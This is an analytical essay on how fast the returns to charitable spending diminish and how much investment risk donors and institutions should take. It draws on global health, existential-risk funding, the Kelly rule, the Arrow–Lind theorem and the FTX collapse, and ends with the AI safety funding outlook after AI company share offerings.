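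η = ln R / ln((S + F)/S)

If the programmes are ten times better, have received $1 trillion and could absorb another $1 trillion, η is 3.3. If they have received only $100 billion, η is about 1. If they have received $1 trillion and could absorb only another $100 billion, η is 24, which Dickens himself found implausible. The method is reasonable, but small changes in the guesses change η a lot.

### Two different curves

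Part of the gap between 0.375 and 3 arises because the two estimates measure different things. In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, Trammell explains that Favaloro and Berger's figure applies when GiveWell-style spending grows and everything else stays the same. An investor needs to know what happens when everything else rises and falls with it. In a boom, other donors and governments have more to spend on health, and poor families have more to spend on food, so each charitable dollar does less good than it would in a slump.

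Suppose funders like GiveWell provide a quarter of all spending to protect poor people's health, and η is 1.5 when x in the formula is that total. If only these funders spend 10% more, the total rises by 2.5% and the value of the next dollar falls by about 3.75%, so someone who looked only at their spending would estimate η at 0.375. If everyone spends 10% more, the value falls by about 15%, which corresponds to an η of 1.5. Both estimates can be correct, and the relevant one depends on how closely other people's spending follows these funders' own.

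Favaloro replied in a comment on Trammell's post that the link is weak from year to year. He noted that the main resources of the rural poor are government spending, foreign aid and subsistence farming, none of which is very exposed to financial markets. He thought it very unlikely that the adjustment would raise η from 0.38 to above 1. In the example, that would require other people's money to rise or fall by more than about 56% as much as the funders' own.

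Favaloro accepted that the link is probably stronger over decades. But a foundation that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent about three quarters of today's assets within 20 years, so the shorter-term link matters more for most of its money. His argument is persuasive for nets and vaccines, but it applies less to causes that depend on a few rich donors, whose fortunes may rise and fall together.

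The value of money can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount available. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) gives the example of work on catastrophic risk, which is most valuable in troubled times. A funder would miss this if she treated η as the only link between markets and the value of her grants.

### How funders set a bar

A funder with a fixed budget should fund the best projects first until the money runs out. The last project she can afford sets the minimum standard for funding. In practice she has to choose that standard before she knows which projects she will find or how much money will arrive later.

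Open Philanthropy compared the good a grant did per dollar with the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its bar for funding was at first 100 times that, about the value of cash transfers to the very poor. In 2019 it tentatively raised the bar to 1,000 times, its estimate for the best programmes GiveWell couldn't yet fund. Favaloro and Berger weren't confident that the bar, or the calculations they compared with it, were correct to within a factor of two.

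By 2023 the bar had risen to about 2,100. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered it from about 2,000 to 1,000 because it expected much more money from its main donors and others. At the new bar, a health grant must save a year of healthy life for $100. If η were 0.375 across all its work, halving the bar would correspond to spending rising more than sixfold. If η were 1, spending would only double. Coefficient Giving believes its returns fall faster than GiveWell's, partly because GiveWell has more outside funders and health programmes are easier to expand than research or advocacy.

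These comparisons are only as accurate as the estimates for individual grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but on average Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. In a similar exercise in 2022, the gap was only 27%. With an η of 0.375, spending would have to grow almost nineteenfold to cut the value of the next dollar to a third. For policy and research grants, disagreement about a grant's value can therefore hide nearly all the effect of diminishing returns.

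Funders of work on existential risk don't have even these estimates. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways to set a funding bar and recommends two. One is to estimate intermediate results, such as useful research papers or contacts with policymakers. The other is to look for clear limits, such as a price so low that a funder should accept it eagerly or so high that she should refuse. Sempere advises against scoring projects on a checklist, because a project with twice the score needn't be twice as good. He also warns against copying other funders' bars, because funders who all defer to each other may leave a good project unfunded.

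### The price of a small reduction in risk

People who try to price existential risk usually estimate the cost of lowering it by 0.01 percentage points. Sempere distinguishes this cost from what the reduction is worth. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500, so it would have been silly to pay more. Similarly, a funder who values a safer world at trillions of dollars should still look for the cheapest way to get it.

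The prices below come from Sempere's calculations, a gut-feeling figure given by a respondent called Linch in an online discussion Sempere cites, and estimates by Greaves and MacAskill and by Shulman and Thornley.

| Basis of the price | Cost of a 0.01-point reduction |
|---|---|
| All the money for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk | About $5.4 million |
| The AI safety community's costs and achievements so far | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
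| Linch's impression of the available grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
| The largest effort humanity could realistically mobilise | About $3 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate for AI safety | $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme | $8 billion to $40 billion |

The highest price in the table is about 22,000 times the lowest. Some of that gap exists because the figures aren't directly comparable. The $5.4 million is a target that Sempere thinks funders should accept eagerly, and Shulman and Thornley's figures cover global catastrophes as well as existential ones. But for the AI safety community alone, the top of the range is almost 700 times the bottom. Sempere assumed that the community had between 300 and 10,000 members and had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. His median price was about $27 million, but his mean was about $94 billion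 because it depends mostly on scenarios in which the work achieved almost nothing.

Sempere's list also includes a figure from Rethink Priorities that shows how easy it is to make mistakes with such numbers. He gives it as a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts it to $1.6 million to $4 million for each 0.01 points. But 0.6 is 60 times 0.01, and dividing the sums he states by 60 gives $133 million to $333 million.

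Sempere reached his $3 billion ceiling by imagining a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removed all existential risk. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs more than this ceiling per unit of risk but still passes their cost-benefit test, because a government can afford a higher price per unit for a small first reduction than for removing all the risk.

Estimating the curvature requires at least two prices, at different levels of spending, so even a reliable price is not enough on its own. If a 0.01-point reduction cost $10 million when the world had spent $1 billion on the problem and $20 million when it had spent $2 billion, η would be 1. But if each price could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the second might be anywhere from a fiftieth of the first to 200 times the first, which would put η anywhere between about −6 and 8.

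### Research

Historical data on research avoid this problem because they cover long periods in which spending grew enormously. Cotton-Barratt cites the steady flow of scientific discoveries and new drugs, as well as industrial experience curves. Each time an industry doubles its output, the cost per unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage. He can explain this with logarithmic returns if spending on learning grows in proportion to production and each improvement multiplies the savings from the others.

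He also shows how a funder could use such data. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months. With logarithmic returns, doubling the resources would add about 14 months, whatever the starting level.

A steady flow of results from growing budgets is weaker evidence about how fast returns fall than it seems. Historians may count only the best few findings of each period as first-rate, in which case the count would stay steady whatever the money achieved. Drug approvals depend on regulators as well as on research. Part of the gain in life expectancy probably came from better food and housing, so a funder who credits all of it to research will overestimate what her money buys.

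In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) studied how funders distribute money among researchers and found that additional money yields less when it is concentrated on fewer of them. A funder can avoid some of this loss by supporting more people, so returns may fall more slowly for a whole field than for one laboratory.

The table collects the main figures for η.

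| Subject | η | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell-style global health (Favaloro and Berger) | 0.375 | GiveWell's projections |
| Global health, including other funders (Dickens) | 1 to more than 3 | Guesses about past spending and remaining opportunities |
| Young research fields (Wagner-Döbler) | 0.5 | Counts of leading contributors |
| Mature research fields (Rescher, Wagner-Döbler) | About 1 | Counts of discoveries and leading contributors |
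| Charitable causes in general (*Asset allocation*) | 1 to 4 | An assumption about consumption |

None of these figures comes from measuring what an extra dollar achieved at two levels of spending on the same cause. There is good evidence of the average effects of health programmes. For example, Coefficient Giving cites a large randomised trial in which mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14%. But a trial like that doesn't show how much less the programme would achieve once it had reached the places with the most deaths.

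The evidence is even weaker for work to prevent catastrophes. Trammell reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy staff were estimating curvature for other causes but didn't want to publish their preliminary results. He worried that intuition would influence such estimates. One contributor told him they had given some weight to a theoretical argument for η = 1 that Trammell considers mistaken. Any η from 0.5 to 2 seems defensible for this work, and whether the $15 billion gamble is worth taking depends on where in that range η falls.

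### When returns rise at first

Every estimate so far assumes that the next dollar does less good than the last. In small projects, the next dollar can do more. An organisation that wants to improve laboratory safety has to pay for a director, an office and legal advice before it changes anything. A new research field needs enough people to check each other's work and train students. A campaign that wins the support of 49% of a legislature may not get a law passed.

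The returns curve is then shaped like an S, steeper and steeper at first and flatter later. Suppose a campaign for a biosecurity law has this chance of success after total spending of x million dollars:

Chance of success = x² / (x² + 16)

On this curve, marginal returns rise until about $2.3 million and then fall. Success per dollar is highest at $4 million. The table shows how many laws a funder can expect to pass if she funds one campaign, splits her money between two identical ones, or first bets everything on a fair coin flip and then funds one.

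| Money available | One campaign | Split between two | Double or nothing, then one campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| $4 million | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $8 million | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

With $2 million, which is below the bend, the funder should concentrate her money. She would do even better to gamble, because $4 million does two and a half times as much good as $2 million, and she should accept the bet even if her chance of winning were only 41%. With $8 million, she should spread her money and refuse the bet. The curvature η rises from −0.2 at $2 million to 1 at $4 million and 2.2 at $8 million, so a single value would be misleading.

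An S-shaped curve can also reverse the usual advice to favour neglected causes. A donor with $500,000 would raise the campaign's chance of success by 8 percentage points if others had already given $2 million, but by only 1.5 points if nobody else had given. Donors in this position need to agree on which campaign to support.

Sometimes the fixed cost is the donor's own research. In a donor lottery, 100 people might each pay in $10,000, and a random draw decides who directs the whole $1 million. Each still directs $10,000 on average, but the winner has enough money to justify weeks of investigation.

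It is unclear how often returns in real causes follow an S-curve. Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern suggests that returns fall even in young research fields, though slowly. Tomasik argues that returns diminish faster at small start-up charities than at large ones that can easily expand. Uncertainty about how much a project needs also smooths out the curve. If a campaign might need anything from $1 million to $1 billion, each dollar after the first million has some chance of being the decisive one, and Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about problems of unknown difficulty applies again. The case for concentrating or gambling is therefore strongest when a funder knows roughly how much a project needs and can't raise that sum more safely.

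How fast returns fall also depends on how quickly the money arrives. Coefficient Giving expected practical constraints to keep GiveWell from spending its whole original 2026 allocation that year. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving asks whether there will be enough good plans, and leaders to carry them out, for the billions that may become available. It is spending faster now partly to help organisations hire staff and expand into new regions, so that they can use larger sums later. Returns may therefore fall steeply if the money is spent within a single year, but much more slowly if it is spread over ten.

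### Several causes at once

If a funder can move on to another problem as returns fall in the first, her overall returns fall more slowly than they would if she funded either problem alone.

Suppose a foundation considers funding work on pandemic risk and nuclear risk. In each cause, the value of the next dollar is 100 divided by total spending in millions of dollars, so η is 1. Other funders already spend $10 million on nuclear risk and nothing on pandemic risk.

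| Foundation's budget | Value of the next dollar, pandemics only | Best division (pandemics / nuclear war) | Value of the next dollar, both causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | $10 million / $0 | 10 |
| $20 million | 5 | $15 million / $5 million | 6.7 |
| $40 million | 2.5 | $25 million / $15 million | 4 |

When the budget quadruples, the value of the next dollar falls by 75% with one cause but by only 60% with two. Over this range, the combined curve has an average η of about 0.66. The advantage doesn't last if no third cause appears, because η is back to 0.99 between $400 million and $1.6 billion.

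In an appendix, Trammell calculates how much a long series of causes could slow the fall in returns. If the amount that others already spend rises evenly from one cause to the next, the combined η is half that of a single cause. But if the causes are identical, as with many equally poor households, the funder supports them all from the start and η doesn't change.

Favaloro stressed that the same thing happens within a cause. Money for malaria goes first to the regions where it saves the most lives, and later to places where saving a life costs slightly more. He concluded that a whole portfolio should have a much flatter curve than any household or village in it, and was sceptical that η could exceed 1. Trammell replied that this effect was more important than he had first thought, but did not clearly outweigh his reasons for caution. Favaloro's argument is strongest for a foundation willing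 to fund anything from vaccines to animal welfare, and much weaker for a fund that can support only one kind of work against one kind of catastrophe.

### What would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be for funders to publish the size and estimated cost-effectiveness of every project they considered, including those they rejected. The slope of this list gives η directly. For example, if a funder could spend $100 million on projects at least ten times as good as cash transfers and $200 million on projects at least eight times as good, η would be about 0.32. Publishing the list every year would show whether new opportunities appear as fast as funders use up the old ones.

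Researchers still need to check the estimates against results. They could use GiveWell's sudden growth to do this, by comparing deaths prevented per dollar in the places it reached before 2026 with those in the places it adds afterwards. To settle the dispute between Trammell and Favaloro, they would also need data on how much government health budgets, aid and poor families' incomes move with the markets in which foundations invest.

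For research and policy work, Sempere suggests comparing people who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. To learn how fast returns fall, a funder would have to repeat the comparison in years with small and large budgets, and see whether the last fellowship awarded made less difference when the budget was large. The money entering AI safety in 2026 could provide such a contrast. A study like this can measure effects on papers, careers and perhaps laws, but estimating how much those effects lower the risk of extinction would still require judgement.

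## Whether institutions should take more risk than individuals

Most people are cautious with their own money because losing half their savings would usually hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. A common rule of thumb is to put 60% of savings in shares and 40% in bonds, because bonds fluctuate less than shares, though they earn less on average. A small donor to a large cause seems free to ignore this rule, because the last dollar of her gift does almost as much good as the first. If so, she should hold only shares, and perhaps borrow to buy more.

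Trammell used to argue for something like this, and *Against much financial risk tolerance* explains why he changed his mind. His main reason applies to correlated risk, which affects all the funders of a cause together, but not to idiosyncratic risk, which one funder bears alone.

### A thousand managers

Trammell imagines a billionaire who is saving for his own future and whose ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds. He divides his $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold 60% shares, the last one should too. She manages only a thousandth of the money, but her shares fall when the other managers' shares fall, which is when the billionaire most needs each remaining dollar.

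The donors to a cause are in the same position as the managers if they all invest in the same markets. Suppose shares are equally likely to rise by 40% or fall by 20%, bonds keep their value, and η is 2. The best portfolio for the cause as a whole is then about 60% shares. The table shows what a small donor achieves by moving one dollar from bonds to shares, if a dollar does one unit of good at today's level of funding.

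| What the other donors hold | Good done by a dollar if shares rise | Good done by a dollar if shares fall | Expected gain from moving one dollar into shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bonds | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 60% shares | 0.65 | 1.29 | About 0 |
| Only shares | 0.51 | 1.56 | −0.05 |

A small donor should therefore try to offset any imbalance in what the other donors hold. If they are too cautious, she should put everything in shares, and if they are too bold, she should put everything in bonds. Being small gives her a reason to take risks only when her returns are unrelated to theirs. For example, an independent bet with the same odds as the shares would be worth about 0.10 units per dollar to her even if the others held the ideal portfolio.

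### Founding a company

Private coin flips are rare, and Trammell thinks the most important real example is founding or joining a new company. A founder usually can't sell most of her company, because buyers suspect that she knows something bad about it or will stop working hard after the sale. She therefore has to keep much of her wealth in one business, and ordinary founders will accept that only if the average reward is high. A small donor hardly minds the idiosyncratic part of the risk, so she should be more willing than other people to start a company.

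In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), the donation adviser Jack Lewars cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares traded since 1926. Most of them earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and the most common outcome was a total loss. Only 4% of the companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

Start-ups also carry a lot of correlated risk, because they tend to rise and fall with the stock market, but by more. If they swing twice as far, a portfolio of 30% start-ups and 70% bonds has about the same correlated risk as one with 60% shares. Trammell concludes that when start-ups held by some donors make up about this share of a cause's funds, the other donors should hold only bonds. For example, if founders hold $3 billion of a cause's $10 billion in start-ups, the cause's funds already carry as much market risk as they should. If most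 of the start-up money is in one or two companies, the other donors should look for investments that do well when those companies do badly.

### The critics' replies

One commenter on Trammell's essay argued that it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its title. A market crash may threaten a rich-country saver's job at the same time as her investments. The needs of the very poor depend more on droughts, storms and local harvests, which have little to do with share prices. A philanthropist who helps them should therefore tolerate more market risk than the saver, even if both have the same η. This argument, like Favaloro's similar reply, applies less to causes that depend on a few rich donors.

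The critic also corrected Trammell's claim that an endowment in safe bonds wouldn't have lost value in 2022, when shares and cryptocurrencies fell together. American government bonds as a whole lost about 13% that year. Only cash or very short-term bonds would have avoided a loss.

Another dispute is whether expected future donations justify taking more risk now. Young workers can reasonably invest their savings in shares because most of their lifetime wealth is future wages, which are fairly steady. Some writers compare a young philanthropic movement to such a worker, since most of its money will come from future donors. Trammell replies that future donations are much less reliable than wages, because causes go out of fashion and donors give less after a crash. Trammell's critic answers that the movement's income may grow much faster than wages do, and that if the movement turns out to be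 a fad, people may be glad it had less to spend. The second point works only if the cause loses support because it was mistaken, and donors can also abandon a cause that still matters.

### What endowments hold, and what a formula recommends

In practice, large endowments take only a little more investment risk than individuals do. Harvard held about 70% shares and 30% bonds until the late 1990s, and large American foundations tend to hold about 70% shares, 10% cash and bonds, and 20% other investments that behave like a mixture of the two. Trammell tentatively recommends an allocation similar to these foundations'.

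A standard formula from 1969, by the economist Robert Merton, recommends far more risk:

Share of wealth to hold in stocks = (μ − r) / (η × σ²)

Here μ is the average return on stocks, r is the return on safe bonds and σ measures how much stock returns vary. Trammell uses 6%, 1% and 14%, which makes the recommended share about 2.55/η.

| η | Recommended share in stocks |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 680%, mostly with borrowed money |
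| 1 | 255% |
| 2 | 128% |
| 4.25 | 60% |

People who hold 60% in stocks therefore invest as if η were 4.25, but with Trammell's figures they spend their wealth at a rate that fits an η of only about 1.1. Economists call this kind of mismatch the equity premium puzzle. One interpretation is that most people invest too cautiously and philanthropists shouldn't copy them.

Trammell thinks the formula leaves out good reasons for caution. Sudden crashes are more common than it allows for, and cutting back itself costs money. A family that becomes poorer has to pay to move house, and a charity that loses a grant has to find a smaller office and dismiss trained staff. *Maybe EA philanthropists should be invest more conservatively, actually* adds that charities find it easier to hire and keep good people when they can promise steady employment.

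A foundation can soften the effect of a market crash on its grantees while staying invested in shares. Some universities base each year's budget on the average value of their investments over three years. Suppose an endowment of $100 million falls to $60 million and stays there. A university that spends 5% of the current value each year would cut its budget at once from $5 million to $3 million. With the three-year average, it would spend $4.3 million in the first year, $3.7 million in the second and $3 million in the third. The same method would give a foundation's grantees time to adjust, but it wouldn't recover the foundation's losses.

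How endowments invest is also weak evidence of how they should invest. As another commenter pointed out, an adviser who recommends holding only shares may lose her job after a crash, while one who recommends the usual mixture of assets has an excuse. The usual mixture may therefore protect advisers as much as the causes the endowments support.

### The Kelly rule

Some investors believe that there is already a mathematical answer to how much risk to take. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied how much of her money a gambler should stake on a series of favourable bets. His rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. On an even-money bet that she wins with probability p, she should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her wealth. If p is 60%, she should stake 20%.

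Under certain assumptions, a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer in the long run than one who follows any substantially different strategy. The table shows the results of 100 such bets as multiples of the starting sum. The last column gives the η for which each stake is best.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average result | Median result | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 2 |
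| 20% (Kelly) | 50 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 | 0 |

The Kelly stake gives the highest median wealth, but a funder wants to do the most good on average. A funder with an η of 2 who stakes 20% of her money on each bet does no more good on average than if she had never bet. She has an even chance of multiplying her money at least 7.5 times, but the cases in which she loses most of it cancel the benefit. If she stakes 10%, the bets are worth as much to her as multiplying her money by 2.8 for certain.

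The Kelly rule is therefore right for a funder whose η is 1, and she has to know her η before she uses the rule. The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection repeatedly, including in a 1979 paper written in words of one syllable.

Christiano offers another argument for behaving as if η were 1. He suggests that a funder's long-run influence depends on the fraction of the world's wealth she controls, and that maximising the expected fraction leads to roughly the same investments as the Kelly rule. Trammell replies that influence may not be proportional to this fraction. Funders with different goals can bargain, and they make the most valuable compromises first, so the first 10% of the world's wealth may give a funder much more influence than the last 10%. In that case, she should invest more cautiously than the Kelly rule recommends.

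### Governments and the Arrow–Lind theorem

Governments have a stronger case for ignoring risk because they can divide it among millions of people. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that under two conditions a government should maximise expected value rather than mark down risky projects as private investors do. The project's results must be unrelated to national income, and the government must spread the gains and losses over a very large number of people.

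The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a formula that shows what each condition does. For a small project, where Y is income, the value after allowing for risk is approximately:

Value = expected net benefit − (η / 2Y) × variance of the benefit − (η / Y) × covariance of the benefit with income

Spreading a risk over many people shrinks the variance term towards zero. Suppose a public project typically turns out $1 billion better or worse than expected, taxpayers earn $50,000 each and η is 2. If a million taxpayers share the risk, each has about $1,000 at stake and would pay $20 to be rid of it, or $20 million in total. If 100 million share it, each has $10 at stake and would pay a fifth of a cent, or $200,000 in total. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind as stressing that the result comes from spreading each risk over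 many people, not from pooling many projects. It would hold for a government with only one project.

Spreading a project's risk across many people doesn't remove the covariance between its returns and their incomes. If a project does badly whenever the economy does, everyone receives a slightly worse result just when they are poorer, and those small losses add up. Arrow and Lind excluded this possibility by assumption. According to *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, a textbook chapter, they supposed that the government pays all the costs, collects all the benefits and shares out the difference in equal, untaxed payments. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A note on the arrow-lind theorem*, objected that real projects often affect taxes. For example, an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes, which the government then taxes.

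Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, accept the theorem for benefits that are independent of the wider economy. But according to the OECD, they think such independence is unrealistic. The OECD warns that governments that assume independence may build too many transport and energy projects that add to the country's economic risk. Britain's Treasury nevertheless ignores this added risk in its guidance, arguing that most projects are small compared with the economy.

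### Why preventing a catastrophe is different

A catastrophe breaks both conditions. If a reservoir goes over budget, 100 million taxpayers may lose $10 each, but if a pandemic kills a third of the population, each person faces a one in three chance of death, however many people share the danger. The benefit of preventing the pandemic cannot be divided into trivial amounts either. It also depends heavily on national income, because prevention does the most good when people would otherwise be worst off.

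The OECD illustrates this with a farmer who earns £4,000 in flood years, which are one in five, and £5,000 in other years. A flood defence would bring him £350 in a flood year and cost him £100 in any other year, so he would lose £10 a year on average. But the gain comes when he is poorer. With the formula above, the defence is worth having if η is above about 0.86, and at an η of 1.5 it is worth £7.40 to him.

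The effect is much larger when the possible loss is large. In another of the OECD's examples, families consume 100 units in a normal year but 10 after a flood. The chance of a flood is again 20%, so the expected damage is 18 units. With η at 1.2, the families would give up 42.5 units, or 2.4 times the expected damage, to remove the danger completely. A government that counted only expected damage would spend far too little on protecting them.

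Most spending against catastrophes slightly lowers the probability of a disaster. Whether such spending works like insurance depends on when people pay. Lowering the chance of the flood from 20% to 19% prevents 0.9 units of damage on average. If the families pay in advance, while they are still sure of having 100 units, they would give up about 2.9 units for this reduction. If they pay in the same year, they would give up only about 0.74, because there is still a 19% chance that they would have to pay when the flood has left them with almost nothing. Societies usually pay for prevention in advance, so the comparison with insurance holds.

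An agency that uses the value of a statistical life shouldn't add an allowance for the risk of dying. That value already reflects what people would pay in advance to be safer, so the allowance would count their caution twice. The theorem still applies to ordinary uncertainty about a programme's costs, so a government can be risk neutral about whether a vaccine factory goes over budget, even if it shouldn't be risk neutral about the pandemic.

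### Why organisations are often too timid

In 1963 Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, use this story to argue that people and companies are far too cautious about risks they can afford. The 100 bets would earn $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing any money is about 1 in 2,300. (Rabin and Bazerman give 1 in 700, which is too high.)

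Samuelson thought his colleague was inconsistent, because someone who would refuse the single bet however rich or poor he became should also refuse the series. Rabin and Bazerman agree that the two answers are inconsistent, but they think the colleague should have accepted the single bet. People face thousands of small risks in a lifetime, so he should have treated the bet as one of a long series.

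Many people refuse even the series because they misjudge it. In one experiment, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students 150 favourable gambles that together had only a 1 in 300 chance of losing money. On average, the students thought the chance was 1 in 4, and only 49% accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a similar problem in companies. They argued that managers tend to treat each decision as unique, which makes them too timid about individual risks. It also makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they imagine how their own plan will succeed and ignore how similar plans turned out. The two mistakes partly offset each other, so a company that corrected only its managers' optimism might become even more timid.

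In a hypothetical company, each of 25 division heads can start a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. If they all go ahead, the company gains $12.5 million on average and has only about a 5% chance of losing money. But if the company judges each division head by her own project, each faces a 50% chance of failure, so all 25 may refuse and the company would miss out on that average gain. Rabin and Bazerman recommend rewarding people for good bets even when the bets fail.

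They also warn against letting departments have different attitudes to risk. They imagine an executive who turns down a certain profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. She then rejects a second project with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Her company will make $64 million or $78 million. If she had reversed both decisions, it would have made $64 million or $80 million, which is better and no riskier.

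Philanthropists may be especially prone to timidity. Lewars finds that many donors invest their wealth boldly, sometimes in a single AI company, and then give only to charities with the strongest evidence. He suggests that a failed grant is more embarrassing than a failed investment, since the donor has to explain it to colleagues and to the friend who recommended the charity. Donors are also slow to abandon failing projects, because charities have no share price to show when something has gone wrong. Hits-based giving is partly an attempt to make failed grants acceptable inside a foundation.

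Rabin and Bazerman make exceptions for risks that could destroy the organisation and for risks that are strongly correlated. An insurer can ignore the risk of any one house fire but shouldn't insure every house on a coast against the same hurricane. Grants against a single extinction risk are more like the houses on the coast, so the argument from repeated bets doesn't justify them.

### Why some organisations are too bold

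Organisations take too much risk when somebody else bears the losses. Suppose a firm has $10 million of its own and holds $100 million for its customers. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $50 million or losing $60 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but limited liability means the owners can't lose more than their own $10 million.

| | If the bet succeeds | If the bet fails | Average |
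|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$50 million | −$10 million | +$20 million |
| Customers | 0 | −$50 million | −$25 million |
| Everyone | +$50 million | −$60 million | −$5 million |

Owners who care only about their own money will take the bet. The temptation grows as the firm gets into trouble, because the owners have less left to lose.

Rabin and Bazerman describe a legal version of the same problem. An insurance company faces a claim for which a jury would award $6 million on average and perhaps as much as $20 million. A second insurer has agreed to pay anything above $5 million. The first company could settle for $5 million, which would be cheaper for the two insurers together. But it can't lose more than $5 million in court and might lose less, so it has no reason to settle.

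A charitable funder rarely has customers, but her mistakes can still harm other people. If she supports a risky biological experiment that goes wrong, she loses the grant money and everyone else is put in danger. A funder who is risk neutral about the good done should count all of those losses, however small her own share is.

### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried made his fortune with the trading firm Alameda Research and then with FTX, and said he intended to give nearly all of it away. In a talk at Stanford, he advised students who planned to earn money for charity to pursue whatever would make the most on average. He told them that if they thought they had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target, they almost certainly weren't being ambitious enough. He expected that someone who followed this advice well would often have a median donation of about zero. He also publicly favoured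 larger bets than the Kelly rule recommends, because he thought the good he could do was close to proportional to his money.

This reasoning was much better when he started than when he failed. With about $1 million, he was a tiny part of any cause he might support, and founding a company fitted Trammell's exception for small donors. By 2022 he had about $20 billion and was one of the largest funders of several small causes, so his losses could no longer be small compared with their total funding. His wealth was also correlated with that of other donors. Shares in Meta and the software company Asana, which provided much of Open Philanthropy's money, fell steeply that year. Yagudin estimated that effective altruism lost two thirds of its money in seven months. If η is 1, a dollar kept in cash would have done three times as much good at the end of that period as at the beginning.

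FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The judge in Bankman-Fried's criminal case later found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. The company's administrators recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, with interest. But many of those customers had owned cryptocurrencies that rose greatly in price while they waited.

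Charities lost money they had been counting on. Bankman-Fried's main philanthropic programme, the FTX Future Fund, had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Its whole staff resigned that November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to keep many of its promises. Some grantees had already hired people or left other jobs. Others had to consider returning money they had received, because FTX's administrators could try to recover it for creditors.

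Unreliable funding can do this kind of damage even when returns don't diminish. Suppose a fund starts ten projects that each cost $1 million a year for two years. Each saves 100 people, but only if it is finished. With a certain $10 million for the second year, the fund saves 1,000 people. Now suppose it instead has an even chance of getting $22 million or nothing, an average of $11 million. If it gets the $22 million, it finishes the ten projects and pays for six more, saving 1,600 people. If it gets nothing, it saves nobody. The average falls to 800 because, without second-year funding, the $10 million already spent saves no one.

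Bankman-Fried's fraud is a separate matter from the size of his bets. FTX let Alameda use customers' deposits, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. A donor who loses her own fortune on an honest gamble may have misjudged the odds or how quickly returns diminish, but she hasn't deceived anyone. FTX's customers never agreed to gamble their deposits, so they would have had grounds to object even if every bet had paid off.

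Nobody can tell from one collapse whether his earlier, honest bets were good ones, since even good bets of this kind would usually end with nothing. It is also hard to know how far his theory of risk contributed to his crimes. The theory doesn't justify them even on its own terms, because a donor who is risk-neutral about the good done must count what customers and grantees stand to lose. The firm in the table above gains $20 million on average by betting with its customers' money, but a donor who counted everyone's losses would turn the bet down.

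## What this means for funding AI safety research

Four years after FTX failed, AI safety groups again expect large donations from people whose wealth is in a young company's shares. AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Estimates of its funding in late 2026 range from a few hundred million dollars a year to more than $100 billion, depending on what one counts. The larger estimates include money that has been promised but not yet granted, and donations to causes other than AI safety.

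### Pledges, grants and money for safety

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a new public benefit fund. Many of its employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give to safety and how much to global health, animal welfare or other causes.

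Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If 1% of that went to AI safety research, the field would receive an additional $400 million a year. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, made a little over $140 million in technical safety grants in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024.

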